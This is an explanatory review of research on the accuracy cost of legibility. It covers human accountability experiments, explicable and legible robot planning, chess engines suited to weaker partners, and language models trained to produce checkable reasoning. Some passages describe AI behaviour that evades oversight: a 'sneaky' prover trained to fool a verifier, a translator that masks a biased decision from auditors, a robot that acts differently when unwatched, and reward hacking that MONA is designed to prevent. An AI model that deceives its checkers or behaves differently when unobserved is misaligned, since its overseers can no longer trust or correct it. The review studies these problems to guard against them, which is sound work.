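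| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.297 | 61% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% |

A separate group that was not held accountable for its forecasts scored 0.411. Its members had joined the tournament by a different route and had no training, so the comparison is rough, although training made no detectable difference among forecasters held accountable for accuracy. Forecasters judged on method apparently did better than those not judged at all, but worse than those judged on results.

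The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. Those judged on method scored only 0.018 worse on average than those judged on accuracy, and the two groups did not differ reliably on another measure of error. The hybrid group did as well as the accuracy group. The gap between the method and accuracy groups appeared only on later questions, which suggests that people judged on accuracy learned more as they went along. Some of the gap may reflect feedback rather than accountability, because the accuracy group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, while the method group saw how events turned out but got no detailed accuracy scores until the season was over.

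In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate of the three. Rewarding a habit can make it a less reliable sign of skill, because some people will then adopt it without the thinking that used to accompany it. The researchers did not test whether this happened here.

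The method group's own forecasts were worse, but its explanations were more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group's explanations. About 85% of all these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was the same for both groups' explanations. Readers therefore gained from the method group's extra effort. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from one another could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for more persuasive explanations.

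### Why an expert may ignore private information

Being watched can change a decision even when nobody asks for an explanation. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) uses a mathematical model to distinguish between an employer observing an expert's action and observing its consequence. In the model, revealing the action can make the expert act to protect their reputation instead of following the evidence.

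His numerical example can be retold as a story about a hospital. Each patient has either an infection or an allergy, with equal probability, and recovers only if the treatment matches the disease. Half the doctors are good. A good doctor always recognises an infection but can only guess when the patient has an allergy. A bad doctor guesses every time. Neither the doctor nor the hospital knows which kind the doctor is, and the doctor cares only about the hospital's opinion.

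If doctors follow their own diagnosis, 5/8 of patients recover. Suppose the hospital sees both the treatment and the result and expects doctors to behave this way. It can then work out which disease the patient had, and it will put the probability that the doctor is good at:

| Treatment given | Patient had an infection | Patient had an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| For infection | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| For allergy | 0 | 1/2 |

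Suppose a doctor diagnoses an allergy, and the diagnosis has a 2/3 chance of being right. Treating the allergy gives the doctor an expected reputation of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, where the zero reflects the fact that a good doctor never misses an infection. Treating for an infection gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. The doctor therefore treats for an infection, although this is probably the wrong treatment. Since every doctor has the same incentive, the hospital can't count on doctors to follow their diagnoses. In the best outcome the model then allows, doctors ignore their diagnoses, half the patients recover, and the hospital learns nothing about which doctors are good.

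If the hospital sees only whether the patient recovered, it cannot tell which treatment the doctor chose. The probability that the doctor is good rises to 3/5 after a recovery and falls to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat gives the second figure as 2/5, but his assumptions imply 1/3, and the conclusion is the same.) The doctor can look good only by curing patients, and so follows the diagnosis.

Information about consequences discourages the conformity that information about actions encourages. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes. He shows that the more likely an employer is to see the result, the more safely it can also watch the action. Watching the action alone is most likely to produce conformity where results take years to appear, as with health system reform.

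The result depends on several assumptions. The hospital cannot pay doctors according to results and can only keep or replace them. One diagnosis must also be a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If good doctors recognised at least three-quarters of allergies, they could follow their diagnoses while the hospital watched, and the hospital would benefit from watching because it would learn more about them. The doctor must also care little about patients. In the example, a doctor would follow the diagnosis if a patient's recovery mattered to them at least two-thirds as much as the difference between being thought certainly incompetent and certainly skilled. Many real doctors presumably care at least that much.

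The hospital in this model also never sees the evidence behind the diagnosis. If it could, it would catch a doctor who treated an allergy as an infection. The model's warning therefore applies to visible decisions whose reasons nobody can verify, and a faithful explanation could be part of the remedy. Prat mentions one real pattern that fits the theory. Professional investors watch US pension funds closely and discuss strategy with their managers, while the many small investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. Yet the pension funds had performed worse. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

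### When accountability improves thinking

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock made the best-known case for accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), which reviewed a large body of research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the forms that do, people learn that they will be accountable before they make up their minds, respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no need to defend what they have already said or done.

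People who must justify a choice can simply agree with their boss if they know what the boss thinks, or look for supporting arguments if they have already taken a public position. When they can do neither, the safest course is to anticipate objections from every side, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. In his experiments, people in this position relied less on the evidence they saw first and were less overconfident.

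People in real organisations often know the views of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies reviewed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Patil and colleagues make a related criticism of the laboratory research that supports process accountability. Participants usually did not know what their judges considered a good method, so they had to think broadly. Organisations often say exactly which methods they approve of, and staff may then follow those methods even when the methods work badly.

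Simonson's results are harder to reconcile with Tetlock's. His students knew in advance that they might have to justify themselves, had no earlier choices to defend and did not know their classmates' tastes, yet the decoys influenced them more than the anonymous group. They also took longer, averaging 25.7 minutes against 23.0. Simonson concludes that accountable people do think harder, but that some of the effort goes into predicting how others will judge the choice. The task may explain the difference. Anticipating criticism helps people find mistakes, such as a neglected piece of evidence, but when two options are nearly equal and nobody can say which is right, the extra thought may produce only a better argument.

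### What may carry over to a trained AI system

These experiments and models concern people, so applying them to AI requires inference. The effect of reward is the most likely to carry over. If reviewers approve recommendations more often when there is an indisputable reason for them, a system trained on that approval will make more such recommendations. This can happen even if the system has no desire to please, because training strengthens whatever earned approval. A reviewer who rates advice before anyone knows the result is also in a similar position to the raters of written justifications in the forecasting tournament. The hybrid group's results suggest that judging advice by its outcomes as well could recover much of the lost accuracy, if those outcomes arrive soon enough and can be measured.

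Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown may be harder to meet with AI than with people. A person facing an unfamiliar audience has to guess at its views, but a system trained on thousands of reviewers' ratings can learn them in detail. Accountability would then reward agreement with the reviewers more than self-criticism. Drawing reviewers from groups with different opinions might help, though the system could learn to give answers nobody objects to, much as some of Simonson's students chose the middle option.

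Fear of blame may not carry over to AI systems. Simonson's students worried about looking foolish in class, and Prat's experts want to keep their jobs, but an AI system has no career to protect in the same way. Its designers can also decide what its reward depends on, whereas a hospital may find it hard to promise never to look at a doctor's treatments. Still, designers who penalise every answer that draws a complaint could produce the same caution without any fear. The findings about remembered cases are also a poor guide to AI, because they reflect how human memory works. A model can calculate the combined effect of many interacting inputs whether or not anyone asks it for reasons. The difficulty begins when its reward depends on a person understanding those reasons.

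## Robots and game players that act so that people can follow them

A machine can also make itself easier to follow by changing what it does. A delivery robot might take the corridor its supervisor expects instead of a faster one, so that its route needs no explanation. This wastes time if the supervisor only watches. But some machines work with people, who may respond better to actions they can follow.

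### Planning for someone with a different map

Robots often surprise people because they have different information from the people watching them. A robot plans with a model of the task, which includes where it starts, what it can do and the cost of each action. The person watching has a different model, which may be out of date. As Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the robot can either conform to the person's expectations or change them by explaining. Researchers call the first approach explicable planning. The robot looks for a plan that works in its own model and is close to the best available plan in the person's model.

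Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined the two approaches. In their method, an explanation is a list of corrections to the person's model, such as "the east door is open". The robot chooses a plan and an explanation together to minimise:

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

Both costs come from the robot's model. The plan must also be the best one in the person's model once the person has heard the corrections. The weight α (alpha) sets how much extra cost counts in the robot's choice.

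In an invented example, a robot carries medicine across a hospital. Its supervisor wrongly believes that a door in the courtyard and three in the service tunnel are locked, so expects the robot to use the main corridor.

| Route | Minutes | Corrections needed | Score at α = 0.4 | Score at α = 0.8 | Score at α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Courtyard | 8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
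| Service tunnel | 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The robot takes the route with the lowest score, which is the tunnel when α is above 1, the courtyard when α is between 0.5 and 1, and the corridor when α is below 0.5. A low α therefore works like a high penalty on explanations. At α = 0.4 the robot spends four extra minutes to avoid three corrections, and it would spend up to two and a half minutes to avoid one. That might be sensible for a rescue robot with a poor radio link, but not for a robot that could text its supervisor.

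Even the most explicable plan sometimes needs an explanation. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot searched a damaged building while its commander used a map from before the disaster. Rubble had blocked the route the commander expected. The robot could clear a different passage, which required one correction to the commander's map, or take a more efficient route through collapsed walls, which required three.

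### What explicable plans cost when people only watch

Chakraborti and colleagues also simulated a Mars rover whose software update let it carry several samples at once. A Martian observer, unaware of the update, believed that the rover had to collect and report soil and rock samples before it could take a photograph. Once in position, the rover needed one action to take the picture, but the Martian expected a plan with six. Avoiding the unnecessary work could require up to six corrections to the Martian's beliefs. In the rover tests and similar ones with a robot bartender, the planner took at most 45 seconds to find a good compromise when the robot's and observer's models differed in two ways, but up to 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

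In an experiment, 27 people acted as the commander of a search robot. Each saw 12 maps, judged whether the robot's plan was the best one, and could give up a few points to see an explanation. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 units with one correction, and fully explicable plans averaged 16 units with none. These averages cover different sets of maps, so they give only a rough idea of how much explicability raises a plan's cost.

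People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the game's scoring, which encouraged caution. Compromise plans made the explanations shorter, but people asked for them roughly as often as they did with the robot's best plans, since both kinds of plan looked wrong on their maps. Nobody had to act on what the robot did, so the experiment could not show whether the robot's extra effort would have led to a better rescue.

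### Showing a partner where the machine is going

A person working with a robot may mainly need to know what it is trying to do. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, distinguish this from predictability, which is how well motion matches what people expect when they already know the goal:

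Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)

Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion)

Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups side by side. A straight path is predictable, but for most of its length it could lead to either cup. A more legible path swings wide to the left, which makes the goal clear sooner but takes longer. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found that legible plans were generally less efficient, although how much more legible a plan could be made varied by task.

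In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could learn to show its intentions and whether this would help a team. In their game, a person and an AI player move around a grid at the same time and cannot communicate. Each has a star and a triangle to choose from, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding.

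The researchers first needed a model of how people guess a player's goal. They recorded 190 people playing with assigned goals and trained a neural network to predict each move. It was right 79% of the time for new players, whereas assuming that people take the shortest path was right only 45% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives an observer's belief about the goal after several moves:

belief in a goal ∝ prior belief × P(move 1 | goal) × P(move 2 | goal) × …

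Each probability is the chance that a typical person with that goal would make that move from that position. To make an AI player's goal easier to infer, Yu and colleagues added a bonus to its usual reward when this model inferred the goal correctly. The bonus was proportional to log P(move | goal). This logarithm is −0.22 for a move that 80% of people with the goal would make and −1.61 for one that 20% would make, so the AI player learned to favour moves typical of its goal.

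The researchers then showed 300 people short sequences of moves and asked which of two goals each player had. People guessed correctly only 55% to 60% of the time for AI players trained without the bonus, and significantly more often for those trained with it. Their guesses were most accurate when the bonus came from the model of real people's moves rather than one that assumed shortest paths.

In the team experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five kinds of AI partner. The most successful kind had trained with a simulated partner that guessed its goal and acted on the guess. Yu and colleagues describe the bonus only for the goal-guessing experiment, so this AI player apparently learned to signal because signalling raised the team's score. In one layout it immediately moved towards the star, and 10 of 12 people chose the star too. An AI player that had trained only with copies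 of itself gave no clear signal there, and only 5 of 13 people matched its goal. In another layout these two kinds did about equally well, because most AI players waited for the person to move first.

A robot's signal helps most when it contains something people need to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people repeatedly pass a robot in a hallway. The people moved more smoothly, and rated the robot as more competent, when it signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. A robot's destination is usually obvious in a hallway. In another experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, but it did not consistently improve their ratings of the robot.

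*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies legible motion to a robot arm that guesses which object a joystick user wants. If the arm's movement makes the guess clear, the user can let go of the joystick when the guess is right or correct it early when it is wrong. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the guess better and put less effort into steering when the arm used legible motion.

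### Chess engines that play for a weaker partner

Chess allows a more precise test because strong programs can measure how good each move is. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied two formats that team a strong player with a weak one. In "tag team", a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move for a piece of that type.

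The weak partner was always Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to a level that about a fifth of players on a large chess website fall below. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine. The researchers built three kinds of strong partner to compete with Leela:

- The tree program explores future positions using only Maia's predictions of good moves and likely results.
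- The lookahead program considers which partner might make each of the next two moves in the tag-team format, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- The retrained program is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

The table shows each program's share of the points against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. The last column is for the tag-team versions.

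| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree program | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Lookahead program | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained program | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Another copy of Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three programs beat Leela in both team formats, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. The last row shows that being weaker and more similar to the partner is not enough. In the tag-team games, the lookahead program's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But the lookahead program's Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

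Some of that difference comes from setting traps for the other team's Maia, which has nothing to do with being easy to follow. Hamade and colleagues separated this from the effect of helping the partner by changing what the lookahead program took into account. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. Helping alone still beat Leela, but by a much smaller margin.

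The programs' results also depended on how well their design matched their partner. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened conventional engine of similar strength, the lookahead program designed for Maia scored only 44%. It did better with programs that imitated 23 particular people, with a median score of 53.3%.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea with real players. Their program chooses one move for a person, who then plays the rest of the game. It uses a model of human play to find the move with the best expected result if a player of that strength continues. In the test, 20 people played 600 games, each starting just after a move chosen by this program, by the chess engine Stockfish or by a model of human play. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the program's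 moves than after Stockfish's, by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level. Stronger players did about equally well with both.

The researchers had picked positions where they expected a gain of at least 20 points. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the gain was just over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400.

None of these chess programs explains its moves. Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can find a good way to follow it up. A player may be able to do that without knowing why the program chose the move, so these results are more direct evidence for choosing actions that people can build on than for choosing actions that are simple to explain.

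### Solo value and team value

The best chess move depends on who will make the next ones. An action's solo value is its expected result if the machine handles everything that follows. Its team value takes into account how people are likely to respond:

Team value of a = sum over responses r of P(r | a) × value of a followed by r

Suppose an engine can recommend a sharp move or a quiet one. The sharp move gives an 80% chance of winning if the player finds the right follow-up and 30% otherwise. For the quiet move, the chances are 65% and 35%. A club player would find the follow-up to the sharp move 40% of the time and to the quiet move 90% of the time. The team's chance of winning is therefore 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% with the sharp move and 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35% = 62% with the quiet one, so the quiet move is the best recommendation for this player. If the engine finished the game itself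 and always found the follow-up, choosing the quiet move would lower its chance of winning from 80% to 65%.

In simulations, Yu and colleagues found that signalling its goal could help or hurt an AI player, depending on its partner. With a partner who tried to infer the goal, a player that had learned to signal scored 0.77, and one trained to expect a partner who ignored its intentions scored 0.66. With a partner who did ignore them, the signalling player scored 0.58 and the other 0.63, because signalling wastes moves if the partner doesn't respond to it.

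Many systems share decisions with a person instead of working alone or handing over completely. Narayanan and colleagues simulated games in which the program could overrule a player repeatedly. For players rated 800, moves suited to human play beat Stockfish's even when the program made as many as half of the moves. For players rated 2400, the advantage disappeared once the program made more than about 5% of them. Choosing actions that suit the person matters less as the machine makes more of the decisions itself.

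A designer who can measure the team's results can train a system on them directly, without a separate reward for being easy to follow. This rewards clarity only where it improves the results, whereas training on an observer's approval rewards clarity everywhere, even when the observer contributes nothing.

### A supervisor who may not be watching

A robot with a supervisor does not fully fit either description. The supervisor does none of the work but can stop the robot. In the hospital example, suppose the supervisor stops the robot if they see it enter the tunnel, and the delivery then takes 20 minutes in total. If w is the probability that the supervisor is watching, the tunnel takes an average of 6(1 − w) + 20w minutes. The corridor always takes 10 minutes, so it is faster on average when w is above about 29%. Below that, conforming to the supervisor's expectations by taking the corridor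 makes the average delivery slower.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) added the effect of trust over many tasks. In its model, people watch the robot less as their trust grows. Trust rises when they see the robot do what they expect or when it finishes a task unwatched, and may fall when they see it do something unexpected. The model had four levels of trust, and the best policy for a simulated rover was to act explicably at the lower three and take the lowest-cost plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level of trust, this policy had an expected long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for always acting explicably.

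The researchers also recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, people could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling pictures. The average total cost was 156 when the robot adapted to their trust and 3,170 when it always acted explicably. The gap is so large partly because the researchers set the cost of some actions involving rubble at up to 245 times that of an ordinary step. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 for the adaptive robot and 0.39 for one that always took the lowest-cost plan.

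This strategy can give the supervisor a false picture of the robot, because the robot behaves as expected while people are likely to watch and differently once they have stopped. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct and acknowledge that a robot with a faulty model should not encourage complete trust. They suggest adding a penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching. In the hospital, if there were a 3% chance that the tunnel had flooded without the robot's knowledge, and a flood caused a 200-minute delay, the tunnel's average time when unwatched would rise from 6 minutes to about 12. The normally slower corridor would then be the better route even if the supervisor never looked.

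## Language models trained to give solutions that others can check

A language model usually writes an argument along with its answer, so pressure to be clear can change either one. Working mainly in mathematics, where they can count the right answers, researchers have measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to give solutions that others can check. They call this loss the legibility tax.

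In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea of training language models to give checkable solutions. They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct. They use "explainability" to refer to how the model reached its answer, right or wrong, so a solution can have either property without the other.

### The prover-verifier game

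Kirchner and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Training alternates between two phases:

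1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to score the correct ones higher. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles.

At first the sneaky prover's solutions easily fool the verifier. They then become training examples for the next verifier, so the same mistakes no longer fool it.

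The most successful version of the prover's reward compares each solution's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If a solution scores above the average, its reward is the difference when its correctness fits the prover's role, and minus the difference when it doesn't. Any solution below the average gets −1. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
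|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect but convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore gets a higher reward for a convincing wrong solution than for a correct one that the verifier doubts. This choice of reward may cause some of the legibility tax. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, so they never tested those solutions on people.

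### What the checkable model gained and lost

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover on correctness alone. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Seventy-five people then judged solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each solution, and made 15,983 judgments in total. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. After the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those it had written before training.

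Training with the game raised accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy with the game and 80% with correctness alone, which would mean that both models started at about 40%. The legibility tax was the 20-percentage-point difference between them.

That figure is specific to the experiment. People had only 45 seconds per solution, so they may have done poorly on the correctness-only model's answers partly because those answers were long. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more legible. Grade-school problems are also no longer hard for language models. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) started with a fairly small model that already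 solved 89% of a standard set of them. A model that gets nearly everything right has little accuracy to lose, so the tax now matters mostly on harder problems.

The size of the verifier mattered too. A verifier a tenth of the usual size made training unstable and led to weak, rambling solutions. One as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to check. The verifier stands in for the people who will check the solutions, so a developer who chooses a poor one can lose accuracy, clarity or both.

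### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to solve each problem and present the solution in the same text. They suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to make its working legible. Kim and Lee built such a system. The first model, the solver, is trained only for correctness and then stays fixed. The second, the translator, reads the solver's working and writes a checkable solution with the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, argues for a wrong one, and a verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

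In the theory behind the game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the two translators respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing strategy. Kim and Lee prove that this happens exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every translated solution whose answer is correct.
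- The verifier rejects every possible solution whose answer is wrong.

This guarantee is limited because the proof assumes a verifier exists that classifies every solution correctly. Such a verifier could have all the answers and ignore the reasoning, in which case the translator could write nonsense followed by the right number. The pressure to write clearly comes from using a verifier too weak to solve the problems alone, and the theorem does not require the verifier to be weak.

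In practice, the split removed almost all of the tax on answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game did far worse in Kim and Lee's experiment than in the original, and they acknowledge that this may be partly because their prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. A fairer test would let it reason first. The translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee had no people judge them. They therefore showed that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not that it makes solutions easier for people to check.

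### A checkable argument for the same answer

Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a looser standard than requiring the translator to state what determined the solver's answer. The translator can reach the same answer by different reasoning and get the same reward, as long as its solution convinces the verifier.

This is harmless for many purposes. Suppose a solver finds a delivery route by trial and error, and a translator writes a proof that no shorter route exists. The driver can rely on the proof even though the solver never used it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

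The difference matters when someone needs to know what the system will do next. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a postcode, and a translator defends the refusal by citing the applicant's debts. The debts might justify a refusal, and every figure might be accurate, but paying off the debts would not change the decision. The post hoc explanations that lenders give under the law can fail in the same way. A translator could also hide a bias from an auditor without producing any false statements about the applicant.

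When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator must keep the wrong answer and make it look reasonable. Kim and Lee partly corrected for this by lowering the reward as an argument for a wrong answer became more convincing. But an argument that scored below the average for its group got an even larger penalty, so the translator still had some incentive to argue convincingly for wrong answers. A careful reader can still find the false step in a mathematical argument, but an argument for a medical diagnosis may depend on facts that the reader cannot check.

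### Whether weaker models can continue a stronger model's reasoning

Many language models now write long passages of reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful this reasoning is to weaker models. The researchers collected 84,396 passages from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. They then gave two much smaller models longer and longer openings of each passage and asked them to finish the problem.

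The main measure is the smaller models' average accuracy across all these portions of the reasoning. If a small model solves 20% of problems after reading a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it, the score is 50%. A second measure records how evenly the successes are spread, so reasoning that reveals the answer in its first line scores badly on it.

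The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but came 11th of 12 on the main measure. Across the study, more accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but that weak models learn little from.

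The evidence for a general conflict is weaker than this suggests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, came first and third for usefulness. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and overall usefulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Usefulness was more strongly correlated with the length of the reasoning, at 0.68. Much of what a weaker reader needs may be the steps that a strong model can skip, and writing them out takes more computing time but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

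The measure also depends on the model that reads the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the value of partial reasoning varied with the type of answer, the second model's competence and whether that model could reason further before answering. On one set of questions, the second model did well before reading any of the first model's reasoning.

Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether complete solutions were right. When a small model flagged a mathematics solution as wrong, that judgment was much more likely to be correct if the solution came from a model with more useful reasoning. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because clear reasoning could not make up for the small models' lack of scientific knowledge. The study did not include human readers.

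### Clearer reasoning without less accuracy

Lee and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning that others could use, and its accuracy rose. They cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and asked a smaller model to finish. The first model earned a reward if its own answer was right, and a second reward with ten times the weight if the smaller model's answer was right.

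| Test | Rewarded for correctness only | Also rewarded for reasoning others can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.6% | 14.8% |

The AIME gain is only about one problem, because the test has 30, but accuracy rose on all three tests, and on a fourth by 0.7 points. Correctness-only training must therefore not have produced the best model available. This is probably because it gives the full reward to a right answer reached by luck, whereas a second model can seldom complete a solution based on a lucky guess. The reward for clarity then adds information about which reasoning was sound. Unlike the prover in the original game, this model was never rewarded for convincing wrong answers.

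In other cases, clearer reasoning is longer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. An AI judge rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The researchers next rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, and the model's accuracy on two other tests stayed the same or improved. On hard mathematics, the same training recovered only 24% of the loss.

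Their reward is closer to a test of faithfulness than the translator's, because it depends on a link between the model's reasoning and what the model does next, whereas a translator writes its argument after the answer is fixed.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer judges promising

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, puts the pressure on actions instead of solutions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it for AI systems that carry out plans with many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any early step that leads to a high reward later, even if nobody understands why it worked. MONA cuts this link and relies on an overseer's foresight:

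Ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step based on how useful it is likely to be, without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn long plans whose steps look promising to the overseer, but it has no incentive to learn a plan that succeeds in a way the overseer can't foresee.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the decision labeled correct matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. Ordinary training rewarded the rewriting step for the later decision, and the model's decisions came to depend on nationality. MONA rewarded the rewriting step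 only for passing a check for mentions of nationality, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the performance of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply, but that of the MONA model did not.

MONA lost as much as 30 percentage points when scored by the standard in the data, but nothing when scored by what the designers wanted, which excluded nationality. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training produced higher scores on the model's own tests, while MONA produced programs that did better on independent tests.

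Under MONA, as with process accountability in people, decisions are judged before their results are known. Adding outcomes to the judgement helped in the forecasting tournament, but with MONA it can bring the problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that followed, nationality again affected the results. An AI system can sometimes influence the measure of its own success, whereas the forecasters could not influence whether North Korea tested a missile.

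### The safety case for paying the price

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what MONA gives up with move 37 of a 2016 game of Go, when the program AlphaGo baffled experts with an apparent blunder that turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which.

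An invented example shows how the choice depends on the chance that a plan's score is misleading. A system that runs a factory can follow plan A, which the overseer understands and which is worth 6, or plan B, which the overseer doesn't understand but which scores 10. Choosing A gives up 4 if B's score is accurate, but gains 11 if B neglects something nobody measures and is really worth −5. B has the higher expected value only if the chance that its score is misleading is below about 27%. If the misleading score could instead hide a disaster worth −1,000, that chance would have to be below 0.4%.

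Better overseers also reduce the loss in decision quality. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if approval perfectly reflects the long-run value of each step. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from that step on, the system does at least as well as the expert. An overseer can recognise a plan's steps as sensible without being able to carry out the plan.

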